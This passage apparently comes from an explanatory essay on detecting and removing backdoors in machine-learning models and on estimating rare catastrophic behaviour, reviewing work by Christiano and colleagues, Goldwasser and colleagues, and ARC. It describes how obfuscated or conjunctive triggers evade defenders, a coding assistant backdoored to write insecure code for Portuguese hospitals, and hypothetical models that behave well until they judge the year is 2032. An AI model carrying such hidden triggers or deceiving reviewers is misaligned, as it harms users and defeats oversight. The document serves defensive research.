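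Without the random choice of trigger, the defender can lose even when the functions are very simple. Suppose each function in the class is a lock that opens for exactly one 20-digit code. An attacker who knew $x^*$ from the start could choose an original lock that opens for $x^*$ and a backdoored lock that opens for some other random code. The two locks disagree on only two codes out of 10²⁰. In the backdoored case, the defender receives a lock and a random code that doesn't open it. In the clean case she receives the same thing, except in the extremely unlikely event that the code fits, so she can only guess which case she is in.

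This attacker succeeds by removing an exception from the original function instead of adding one. In the actual game, the attacker must commit to $f$ before $x^*$ is drawn at random, so the original lock almost certainly doesn't open for the trigger.

The assumption also limits the theorems to randomly chosen triggers. Whoever planted the coding assistant's backdoor chose the combination of Portuguese, calendar code and hospitals deliberately. A defence that works for random triggers might fail for this combination, particularly if the clean model already behaved unusually on such requests.

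### Relearning the function from small samples

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, suppose the class contains the rules of the form "output 1 if the temperature is at least $t$". A single temperature can receive either output, depending on $t$. But no rule outputs 1 at the lower of two temperatures and 0 at the higher, so the VC dimension is 1.

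For a class of VC dimension $d$, a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of at most

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor. Her confidence approaches certainty exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/d$.

She relearns the function from samples small enough that most miss the backdoor. For example, with $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, she draws about 200,000 random inputs, labelled by the function she received, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in hand. At most 20 per cent of such samples include an input on which the backdoor changes the answer. With a clean sample, the best general prediction method errs at most about once in 20,000 times. She repeats the prediction 2,000 times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most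 predictions differ from the function's own answer. Her chance of a wrong verdict is then at most about 0.02 per cent.

Much larger samples would usually include examples of the backdoor, and the predictions could then reproduce it. Activation matching relies on a similar idea.

The defender can't do much better than this bound. An attacker can restrict the inputs to a set on which every pattern of answers is possible, and choose the original answers by tossing coins. Changing one answer gives another equally likely pattern, so the other answers don't help the defender detect the change.

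A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch at run time, although it is harder to find by ordinary testing. A model with a billion 8-bit weights can represent at most 2 to the power of 8 billion functions, so its VC dimension is at most 8 billion. The proof guarantees a confidence of at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$. If each feature of the trigger is active independently on 1 input in 100, this bound gives the following figures.

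| Order of the trigger | $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% (guessing) |
| 6 | 10⁻¹² | 88% |
| 7 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 99.9% |

Nobody could run this defence on such a model, because for order 7 each vote would need about 2 × 10¹³ samples, and the general prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for a method that needs no relearning. The defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those that mostly agree with the one she received, and compares the two functions' answers on the given input. For a neural network, they suggest approximating this by slightly disturbing the weights, which might take little enough computation to be practical.

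### Limited computing power

A class is efficiently learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, to any desired accuracy, whatever the distribution of inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can replace the slow prediction method with that algorithm and take a vote as before. As in the unlimited case, $\varepsilon$ must be small enough for most samples to miss the backdoor.

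Some classes are defendable without being learnable. Suppose a class contains $2^n$ functions on $n$ bits, each with randomly chosen outputs. Any two of them disagree on about half the inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original. But the class isn't learnable, because the outputs follow no pattern. Christiano and colleagues then let each function have one special-case input, which makes backdoors possible. The defender still wins, because she can check the function's description to see whether her input is the special case.

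Assuming that a trigger can be learned may be reasonable when an attacker plants the backdoor only by mislabelling training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this kind of attack is itself a way of learning the trigger. The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that can tell triggering inputs from others, and anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get such a model. An attacker therefore can't plant a trigger this way if it is too hard to learn.

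Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depend on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When finding the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender needs examples of inputs that activate the trigger. An investigator might have enough after several Portuguese hospitals had received insecure code, but she would have none before the first incident. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or, as in the game, chooses the function directly.

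An attacker with that freedom can defeat every efficient defender if the class is large enough. Christiano and colleagues prove that this holds for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable, does too.

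The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which combines an input with a secret key to produce a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. Anyone with the key can make a "punctured" key, which gives the correct bit for every input except one. The correct bit for that input still looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

The attacker's original circuit is an obfuscated program containing the full key. After $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$, stores the wrong answer for $x^*$ in the program, and obfuscates the result. The two circuits disagree only on $x^*$.

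As with obfuscated networks, the proof that the defender can't tell the original program from the backdoored one uses an imaginary third program, here with the punctured key and the right answer for $x^*$. The third program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in one stored bit, and without the full key, the right bit and the wrong bit both look random. So no efficient method can do noticeably better than guessing, even given the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power could almost always tell the original and backdoored programs apart, because one input in $2^n$ is extremely rare. So could a defender with the full key, who could calculate the right answer and compare it with the program's.

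*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lets the defender query the clean function before deployment and consult an all-powerful AI that may lie. She records the clean function's answers on many random inputs and considers every function in the class that matches them all. She flags each new input unless the AI proves that more than 99 per cent of those functions agree with the supplied model on it. Interactive proofs let her check such claims with little computation. This method makes all polynomial-size circuits defendable against a random trigger, but the AI would have to count an astronomical number of functions and supply a proof for every input after deployment.

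### Decision trees and unusual depth

For decision trees, the defender needs neither help nor relearning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits, with each answer determining the next question, until it reaches a leaf that contains its output. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a random input reaches a given leaf with probability $2^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of different questions on the path to that leaf.

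Suppose a clean tree always outputs 0, and the backdoored version outputs 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1. Every path to a leaf labelled 1 must test all 20 bits. If a path omitted one, flipping that bit would lead to the same leaf, and the tree would output 1 on an input that lacks part of the trigger. Each such leaf is therefore at least 20 levels deep, and a random input reaches it with probability at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

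The defender counts the questions on an input's path through the tree and raises the alarm if there are too many. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, she can keep false alarms below 1 per cent by rejecting any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. A random input has a probability below 0.01/1,000 of reaching any given leaf that deep, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they receive less than 1 per cent of random inputs. The 20-bit trigger exceeds this threshold.

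A backdoored leaf can be shallower if the clean function already depends on part of the trigger. Suppose the clean tree outputs 1 only when the first ten bits are all 1, and the attacker wants to change that output to 0 when the next ten are all 1 too. The backdoored tree can test the second ten first and output 0 immediately if they are all 1. This changes the output only when all 20 bits are 1, as the attacker intended. The trigger now reaches a leaf at depth 10, so the alarm does not go off.

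The random choice of trigger limits this trick, since chance picks an input whose first ten bits are all 1 only once in 1,024 games. More generally, let the trigger reach depth $D$ in the clean tree and $D^*$ in the backdoored tree. All inputs that share both leaves with the trigger receive different answers from the two trees, so

$$2^{-(D + D^*)} \le \varepsilon$$

With 1,000 leaves, at least 99 per cent of random triggers have a clean depth of 16 or less. If $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$, the two depths must add up to at least 34, so the backdoored depth is at least 18 and the alarm sounds. The guarantee therefore covers an AND of 34 or more bits, however the attacker arranges the tree. It covers an AND of 20 only in simpler cases such as the first example.

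Depth is a good measure of rarity only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely at each question. If every feature is active on 1 input in 100, then the answer to all 20 questions is "no" for 82 per cent of inputs, while three "yes" answers have a probability of one in a million. The defender could use the probability of the whole path instead of its length. The argument still works if the features are independent, but Christiano and colleagues don't prove it for correlated ones.

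They call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function computes its answer. The defender runs the tree once on the given input and draws no samples. Relearning uses only the function's answers and takes far longer. The depth test also covers all the conditions on the path together, so it can flag an input even when every condition is individually common.

A similar test is harder to find for circuits, where many calculations share the same gates. The simplest test, which looks for rare inputs to individual gates, already fails on Read's formula. Christiano and colleagues left open whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. In these shallow circuits, doubling the number of inputs adds only a fixed number of layers. If a standard problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard, these circuits are not efficiently learnable, so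 relearning doesn't help. The obfuscation proof doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only the larger class of circuits. The question still seems to be open, since the defender in the LessWrong essay has access to the clean function and a powerful AI.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

A defender can also try to make triggers ineffective without deciding whether one is present. For example, randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

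Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from a lecture at MIT, give the standard guarantee. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and the winning answer has probability $p$. The smoothed model then gives the same answer everywhere within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies agree, $R$ is about $2.3\sigma$, but if only 60 per cent agree, it is about $0.25\sigma$. A trigger that changes the input by less than $R$ can't change the smoothed answer.

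The defender therefore has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. More noise protects against larger changes but blurs the differences the model needs for its ordinary task. In their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing preserves accuracy if the true answers vary smoothly enough. But they warned that an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, or use error-correcting codes to make the signature backdoor withstand the noise.

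An attacker who wants to affect one particular input can more simply use a model that gives the wrong answer throughout that input's neighbourhood, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The noisy copies of the input then agree on the wrong answer, and the neighbourhood is too small a part of all inputs to affect overall accuracy.

Conjunctive triggers made of natural features cause the same problem. Rewording a request from a Portuguese hospital leaves all three features in place, so every version may produce the security hole. The defender would have to remove features at random. If she removed each one half the time, all three would survive in only an eighth of the versions, and larger conjunctions would survive even less often. Most answers would then contain sound code, but many would be in the wrong language or for the wrong kind of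 business.

### Further training

Further training can fail to remove a network's response to a trigger, because every network has an equivalent that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues construct this equivalent by adding one layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output, so every gradient is zero. Their theorem doesn't cover methods that change many weights at once, such as pruning.

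In *IU* (2026), fine-tuning and two other standard repair methods mostly reduced the success rate of an image backdoor's trigger by less than 5 per cent. *TARE* (2026) reports that whether a method removes a backdoor depends on the case, so success with one model and attack is weak evidence that the method will work on another. In its analysis of a standard benchmark, repair also lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points in models that had never been poisoned. This loss matters to a defender who can't detect backdoors, because she has to repair every model.

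More precise methods require information that the defender may not have. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that removes backdoors from language models, but only after someone has identified the trigger and how it enters the prompt.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach applies to tasks where the answer to one question follows from the answers to other, random questions.

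Suppose an attacker has rigged a calculator so that it adds correctly except on a few secret pairs of numbers, and a user needs 1,234 + 5,678. She picks a random number, say 4,000, adds it to one term and subtracts it from the other. The calculator receives 5,234 + 1,678 and returns the same total, 6,912. The attacker can't predict which pair the calculator will receive, so it is unlikely to be one of the secret pairs. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common total makes an error very unlikely.

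The same trick works for polynomials. Alam and Saalmann describe a version in modular arithmetic, where the defender draws a random line through the suspicious input $x^*$ and queries the model at other points on the line. Along the line, a polynomial of degree 2 in many variables becomes a quadratic in one variable, $q(t)$, with $x^*$ at $t = 0$. Three values determine a quadratic. If the model returns 6, 11 and 18 at $t = 1, 2, 3$, then

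$$q(0) = 3q(1) - 3q(2) + q(3) = 18 - 33 + 18 = 3$$

The answer for $x^*$ is 3, whatever the model would have output on $x^*$. Each query, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. If the model is wrong on at most 1 input in 9, all three values are right at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes an error less likely. These queries can fall anywhere in the input space, whereas smoothing queries points close to $x^*$, where the attacker may have corrupted every output.

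Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for three kinds of task, each with inputs drawn uniformly from a known set. When the true answers are close to a linear function of $n$ real numbers, the defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$. But small errors in the model can grow by a factor of up to $20n$, so when $n$ is 1,000, an error of 0.0001 could become 2. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved method reduces this growth and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer in either direction.

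For functions close to a polynomial of degree $D$, the factor is roughly $(nD^2)^D$, ignoring constants. For a quadratic with 1,000 inputs, this is 16 million, so the supplied model would have to be extremely accurate.

Fourier-heavy functions, which take bits as inputs, are the most relevant to conjunctive triggers. If each bit is +1 or −1, every function is a weighted sum of products of bits. A function is Fourier-heavy if every product that appears has a substantial weight. For example, the majority of three bits is

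$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$$

This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. A backdoor that reverses the answer when 20 particular bits are all +1 changes each weight by at most about two millionths, because it affects only one input in a million. The defender can query the suspect model to find the products with large weights, re-estimate those weights from clean data, and build a new function from them. The backdoor is too rare to affect which products she finds, so the new function doesn't contain it.

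None of these methods depends on how the attacker built the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small clean sample. The methods mainly assume that the task's true answers are close to a function of the right kind. The attacker may choose the input, as the person who planted the Portuguese hospital trigger did, whereas the game of Christiano and colleagues requires a random trigger. In return, the defender accepts an answer that may not exactly match what a particular clean model would have given, but is accurate on average and almost independent of the supplied model.

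Nobody has shown that writing code or answering questions has the necessary structure. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way". A user of the coding assistant could try a rough version by asking in English for date-handling code for an unspecified business, then separately requesting a Portuguese translation of the comments, so that no request contained all three features. But a user who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of separating the right features, and no theorem guarantees that combining the pieces will give the answer she needed.

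## Estimating the chance of a rare combination without finding it

Run-time defences take effect only when a trigger arrives. A reviewer could instead try to estimate beforehand how likely a model is to do harm, without finding any input that makes it do so. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, proposed this in 2024.

The estimate concerns a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs, and a catastrophe detector $C$, which outputs 1 if it judges the model's answer harmful. The quantity to estimate is

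$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

For the coding assistant, $D$ could be a broad range of programming requests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that the detector could be another language model that reads the code and outputs whether it contains bugs. The model and the detector together form one larger network, and the reviewer can study all of it.

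Suppose the assistant's trigger had five features, each active independently on 1 request in 100. A reviewer who only ran tests would need about 10 billion requests to expect a single security hole. But if she can see from the weights that the harm requires all five features, she can measure each feature's rate to within about 10 per cent using only 10,000 requests. Multiplying the five rates gives an estimated chance of $10^{-10}$ per request. This step uses the presumption of independence, which means she takes the product of the separate chances as her estimate unless she finds a reason to correct it.

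*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about this research, describes what amounts to a conjunctive trigger of order 3. A model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers write fake news from 2032, but the model notices mistakes, such as an implausible president, so the testers fill in the doubtful details at random. Inside the model, three neurons each check one detail, and the model behaves harmfully if all three fire. An estimator could find this structure in the weights even if nobody knew an input that would make any of the three fire. Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimated probability of harm.

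### Twenty features and a common cause

ARC's own illustration uses a larger conjunction. The detector flags an action only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If the model has a feature for each direction, and each feature is active with probability 1/100, then the presumption of independence gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

No amount of testing could confirm a probability that small, so the estimate rests entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. If a single circumstance activates all 20 and nothing else activates any of them, the true probability is 1/100, which is $10^{38}$ times the estimate.

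Many possibilities lie in between. Suppose a common cause is present on a fraction $w$ of inputs, and each feature is then active with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On all other inputs, the features are independent and just common enough to keep each one's overall rate at 1/100. The chance that all 20 are active is then almost exactly $w \times 0.9^{20}$, or about $0.12w$.

| Common cause | Correlation between two features | Chance that all 20 are active |
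|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| On 1 input in a billion | 0.00000008 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| On 1 input in a million | 0.00008 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| On 1 input in 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Always active together | 1 | 10⁻² |

A common cause that is present on only one input in a billion can raise the chance of the full combination by 30 orders of magnitude, yet it hardly changes the correlation between any two features. A reviewer would need more than 100 trillion inputs to distinguish that correlation from zero. Looking for inputs on which many of the features are active together would work better, because the common cause typically activates 18 of the 20. But a sample of 10 million inputs has only a 1 per cent chance of including an input on which the common cause is present.

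Even a correlation of exactly zero isn't enough. Suppose each feature's strength is equally likely to be positive or negative, and on 1 input in 1,000 all the strengths become so large in magnitude that nearly every positive one is above its threshold. The signs are independent, so the correlations are zero. But all 20 features are active together with probability about $0.001 \times 2^{-20}$, or one in a billion.

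The estimate can also be too high. If two of the features never occur together, the true probability is zero and the estimate is a false alarm.

ARC argues that the estimate doesn't need to be accurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model is extremely unlikely to take one by accident. The estimator therefore only has to detect that some conditions would lead the model to take one deliberately. On this view, finding the mechanism that joins the 20 features in the illustration is useful whatever the estimated probability. A reviewer who treats $10^{-40}$ as a guarantee of safety could be badly wrong.

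The detector can also spoil the comparison. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, those errors will hide a trigger with a probability of $10^{-10}$. ARC acknowledges this and does not yet know how to build an accurate enough detector.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC considered automating such estimates by describing the distribution of activations at one layer, calculating the distribution at the next, and continuing layer by layer to the output.

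The simplest version models each layer's activations as a multivariate Gaussian, with an average for every activation and a covariance for every pair. The estimator calculates the averages and covariances that the next layer would have, treats that layer as Gaussian too, and repeats, without needing an example of harm.

However, a Gaussian describes rare features poorly. If a feature is 1 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest, its probability of reaching 1 under a Gaussian with the same average and variance is about $10^{-23}$.

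A Gaussian also contains no information about triples beyond what follows from the pairs. For example, suppose three features are each active half the time, and the number of active features is always odd. Then all three are active together on a quarter of inputs. If the number is always even instead, all three are never active together. The averages and covariances are the same in both cases.

ARC's other version describes the activations as a sum of feature directions, with each feature's strength drawn independently from its own distribution, so it can represent a feature that is usually off. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it calculates its training loss from the estimated distribution at the previous layer instead of from samples. In principle, an event that appears in no sample can therefore still affect the result.

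In practice the effect may be too small to matter, because the loss is still an average. For example, ARC says a "lethality" feature might be important for predicting catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical activations. ARC lists finding a loss that gives such features enough weight as one of the "major open questions".

ARC also considers the whole layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that the estimator doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. In an example from Thomas Read, who also devised the formula with the ordinary-looking gates, $h(x)$ is a scrambled yes-or-no property that is true of half of all inputs. The network's first layer computes $h(x)$ and passes it on along with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. But an estimator that can't detect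 how $h(x)$ depends on $x$ treats the first answer as a coin toss unrelated to $x$, and estimates 0.5. If harm required 20 such agreements, each about a different property, the estimated chance of harm would be about one in a million, even though harm would occur on every input.

The other flaw concerns which activations the estimator allows. Suppose a function with $N$ possible inputs is equally likely to output 0 on all of them or to output 1 on exactly one hidden input, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A sensible estimate of the chance that a random input gives 1 is $1/(2N)$. But if the estimator allows only activations that real inputs can produce, its answer must be the exact frequency for some distribution of real inputs. That frequency can be above zero only if the hidden input exists, which the estimator cannot determine.

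Allowing impossible activations causes a different error. Some networks might check whether their own activations are consistent. The check would always succeed when the network runs, but the estimator would give it some chance of failing. ARC's tentative solution is to keep only summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, even if no actual distribution could have produced them.

### Tests on small language models

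In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared several estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have produced no examples of the event.

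Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution and $H(x)$ is 1 when the event occurs, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[H(x) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,H(x)\right]$$

For example, suppose a trigger has order 3 and each of its features is active on 1 input in 100. If the reviewer draws inputs on which each feature is active half the time, an eighth of them contain the full trigger. Each of those inputs is given a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 0.000008, so the average comes to one in a million, which is correct. It is hard to know which features to make more common. Wu and Hilton's methods used gradients to find helpful tokens, and an exact AND could make them fail for the same reason that it makes a greedy search fail.

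The alternative was activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's final activations or output scores and estimates how often the event would occur under it. The best method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. A sorting trick avoids checking each one individually.

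Suppose an event requires one condition in each part, and each condition holds on 1 input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs has about a 0.07 per cent chance of containing an input that meets both conditions. But each condition appears in the sample between six and seven times on average, so about 43 of the artificial samples contain both, and the estimate is close to the true $10^{-8}$. The method doesn't help if both conditions fall in the same part.

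Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a measure based on the Itakura–Saito divergence. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the error is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average error over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
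|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. Giving QLD many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse. Wu and Hilton concluded that this limit came from QLD's assumption of independence.

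They still preferred the extrapolation approach in the long run, because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled 256-bit summary) of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the chance of getting that hash.

The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Under their measure, an estimate of zero has an infinite error, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real review. They repeated the tests without the adjustment, using a measure that stays finite at zero. On the four-layer model, with roughly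 equal penalties for estimating too high and too low, the importance sampling methods had average errors of 380 and 707, compared with 47 for QLD. Importance sampling often failed to find the event and returned zero.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the shares that survive each stage gives the probability, so nine stages that each keep a tenth would reach $10^{-9}$. The method's average error on the four-layer model was 28. But when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD did better on all three models because it tends to overestimate, which a safety reviewer would probably prefer.

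The new method has to assume a distribution for the activations, and the shape of its tails mattered greatly on the hardest inputs. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 tokens. With a Gaussian, the estimates for 11 of them were at least 1,000 times too low. With a distribution that allows more extreme values but keeps the activations independent, this fell to one token, and letting extreme values occur together reduced it to zero. Assuming independence was also the problem in the example of 20 features, but the evidence that it matters here is very thin, because the last step rests on a single token and two easier input distributions showed no such difference.

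All these results come from tiny models and random strings of tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), studies more realistic behaviour but addresses a different question, which is how often a model would give a harmful answer if someone repeated the same request. The researchers sample from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, then correct the estimate to account for using those versions. This takes between a tenth and a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing, and about 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

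An estimate for one request doesn't measure the effect of a trigger that the request doesn't contain. If the coding assistant always writes sound code for an English bakery, the correct estimate for the bakery's request is zero. The method could still help with requests that contain only part of the trigger. If requests for Portuguese calendar code that weren't for a hospital produced a security hole once in 10,000 answers, a reviewer could measure that rate with much less computation.

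### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since returned to simpler networks, aiming to estimate their behaviour at least as well as random sampling can. It conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. In the version in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, every network architecture and level of precision has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

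ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose a function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others, and we want its average over the first $2^{30}$ numbers. Someone checks 1,000 of them and finds an average of 0.1. A sampler would report 0.1 for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero unless there is a reason to expect otherwise, so it divides the sum of the checked values, 100, by $2^{30}$ and reports about 0.0000001.

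By the same rule, a million clean tests of the coding assistant wouldn't by themselves justify a low estimate for untested requests, and inspecting features one at a time can't prove safety either. The essay rejects analysing a model one neuron at a time because deception would depend on how the components interact. The parts have to be "both individually benign and unable to coordinate", and a conjunctive trigger violates only the second condition.

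The main success so far is with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents algorithms that estimate the average output of simple layered networks without sampling. Parulekar and Liu note that the algorithms can also beat sampling on some low-probability events. The algorithms track cumulants, which are statistics that include averages, covariances and relationships among three or more activations, so they can include the kind of three-way relationship that a Gaussian leaves out. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve them.

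Estimation is much harder for a trained network because training creates structure that the estimator has to find. Hilton accepts that an estimator may need "advice" that points out a backdoor, since there may be no efficient way to discover one unaided. Obfuscation could make finished weights unreadable, so ARC hopes to collect the advice by recording each new structure as it forms during training. This would not help a company that receives only a finished model from an untrusted contractor. In its essay, ARC also admits that its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

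The plan also lacks a solution for real inputs. ARC is willing to learn about them from samples, because training might optimise a model to deceive the reviewer, but nobody has optimised the world to do so. However, whether 20 features share a rare common cause can also depend on the world, and samples are then just as unlikely to reveal it.

### Hard problems and unfamiliar inputs

ARC doesn't expect to estimate every small probability accurately. Doing so for every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't change this, because they are not known to run in polynomial time.

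3-SAT also shows how a rough estimate can improve. A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each usually an OR of three variables or their negations. Random values satisfy such a clause with probability 7/8, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of $(7/8)^c$ for $c$ clauses. In ARC's example, which has three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67 per cent and the true figure is 62.5 per cent.

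The error can be much larger if the clauses have something in common, such as a variable that appears in 20 of them, always in its positive form. Half the time that variable is true and satisfies all 20 clauses at once. Accounting for this raises the estimate by a factor of about seven. ARC describes ways to include such patterns, but each method misses others.

Suppose a model acts catastrophically only on inputs that satisfy a particular formula. If the formula was chosen at random, the average chance that an input satisfies a random formula is a reasonable estimate of the risk, even though nobody can efficiently check it. But if training selected the formula because it is easy to satisfy, that estimate could be far too low. In that case, the training process must have contained the information that led to the choice, and ARC hopes that an estimator running alongside training could use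 this information with a similar amount of computation. This hope doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the hardness result covers every possible function and the hope concerns only models that training produces.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution the reviewer chose. If each of the 20 features were active half the time, still independently, the probability of all 20 would rise from $10^{-40}$ to about one in a million. ARC suggests adding noise to ordinary inputs, or treating a team of testers as a random process and estimating its chance of finding a catastrophic input, even if the team never finds one. Most of the catastrophic inputs in a broad distribution, however, may be nothing like those that occur in practice.

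Hilton adds that a reviewer may be able to define a distribution without being able to sample from it. For example, the reviewer could ask how the model behaves on inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, even though she can't produce one. In principle, she could ask the same about inputs that carry a valid signature under a known public key.

She would still have to think of the right condition. ARC describes a model that behaves harmfully only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it predicts somebody will eventually find. If the reviewers don't know about the puzzle and their distribution leaves out its solution, their estimate can be exactly right for that distribution and still miss the danger. ARC says the estimate must use as much information about future inputs as the model has, but it has no method yet for extracting that information.

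## What undetectability implies for safety claims based on listing features

An estimate of risk applies only to the inputs that the reviewer had in mind. A complete list of a model's features seemed to offer something better, because it would cover the whole network and therefore every input. The argument from such a list to a safe model has three premises:

- The list is complete.
- The reviewer judges every feature on it correctly, and all of them are harmless.
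- Harmless features cannot combine into harm.

Hardly anyone defends the argument in this unqualified form, and Elhage and colleagues never did. Stating it this way is still useful because different objections apply to different premises. A conjunctive trigger can make the conclusion false even when the list of features is complete and every judgement about them is correct.

### Is the list complete?

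In a personal essay, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguished two claims that people often confuse. Smith considers the weaker claim, that networks represent many features as directions in their activations, well supported. The strong feature hypothesis is that such directions make up the entire computation and that a person can understand each one in isolation. A claim that a list of features is complete depends on the strong hypothesis, which Smith thinks is probably false. Finding another feature for Arabic or the Golden Gate Bridge supports only the weaker claim.

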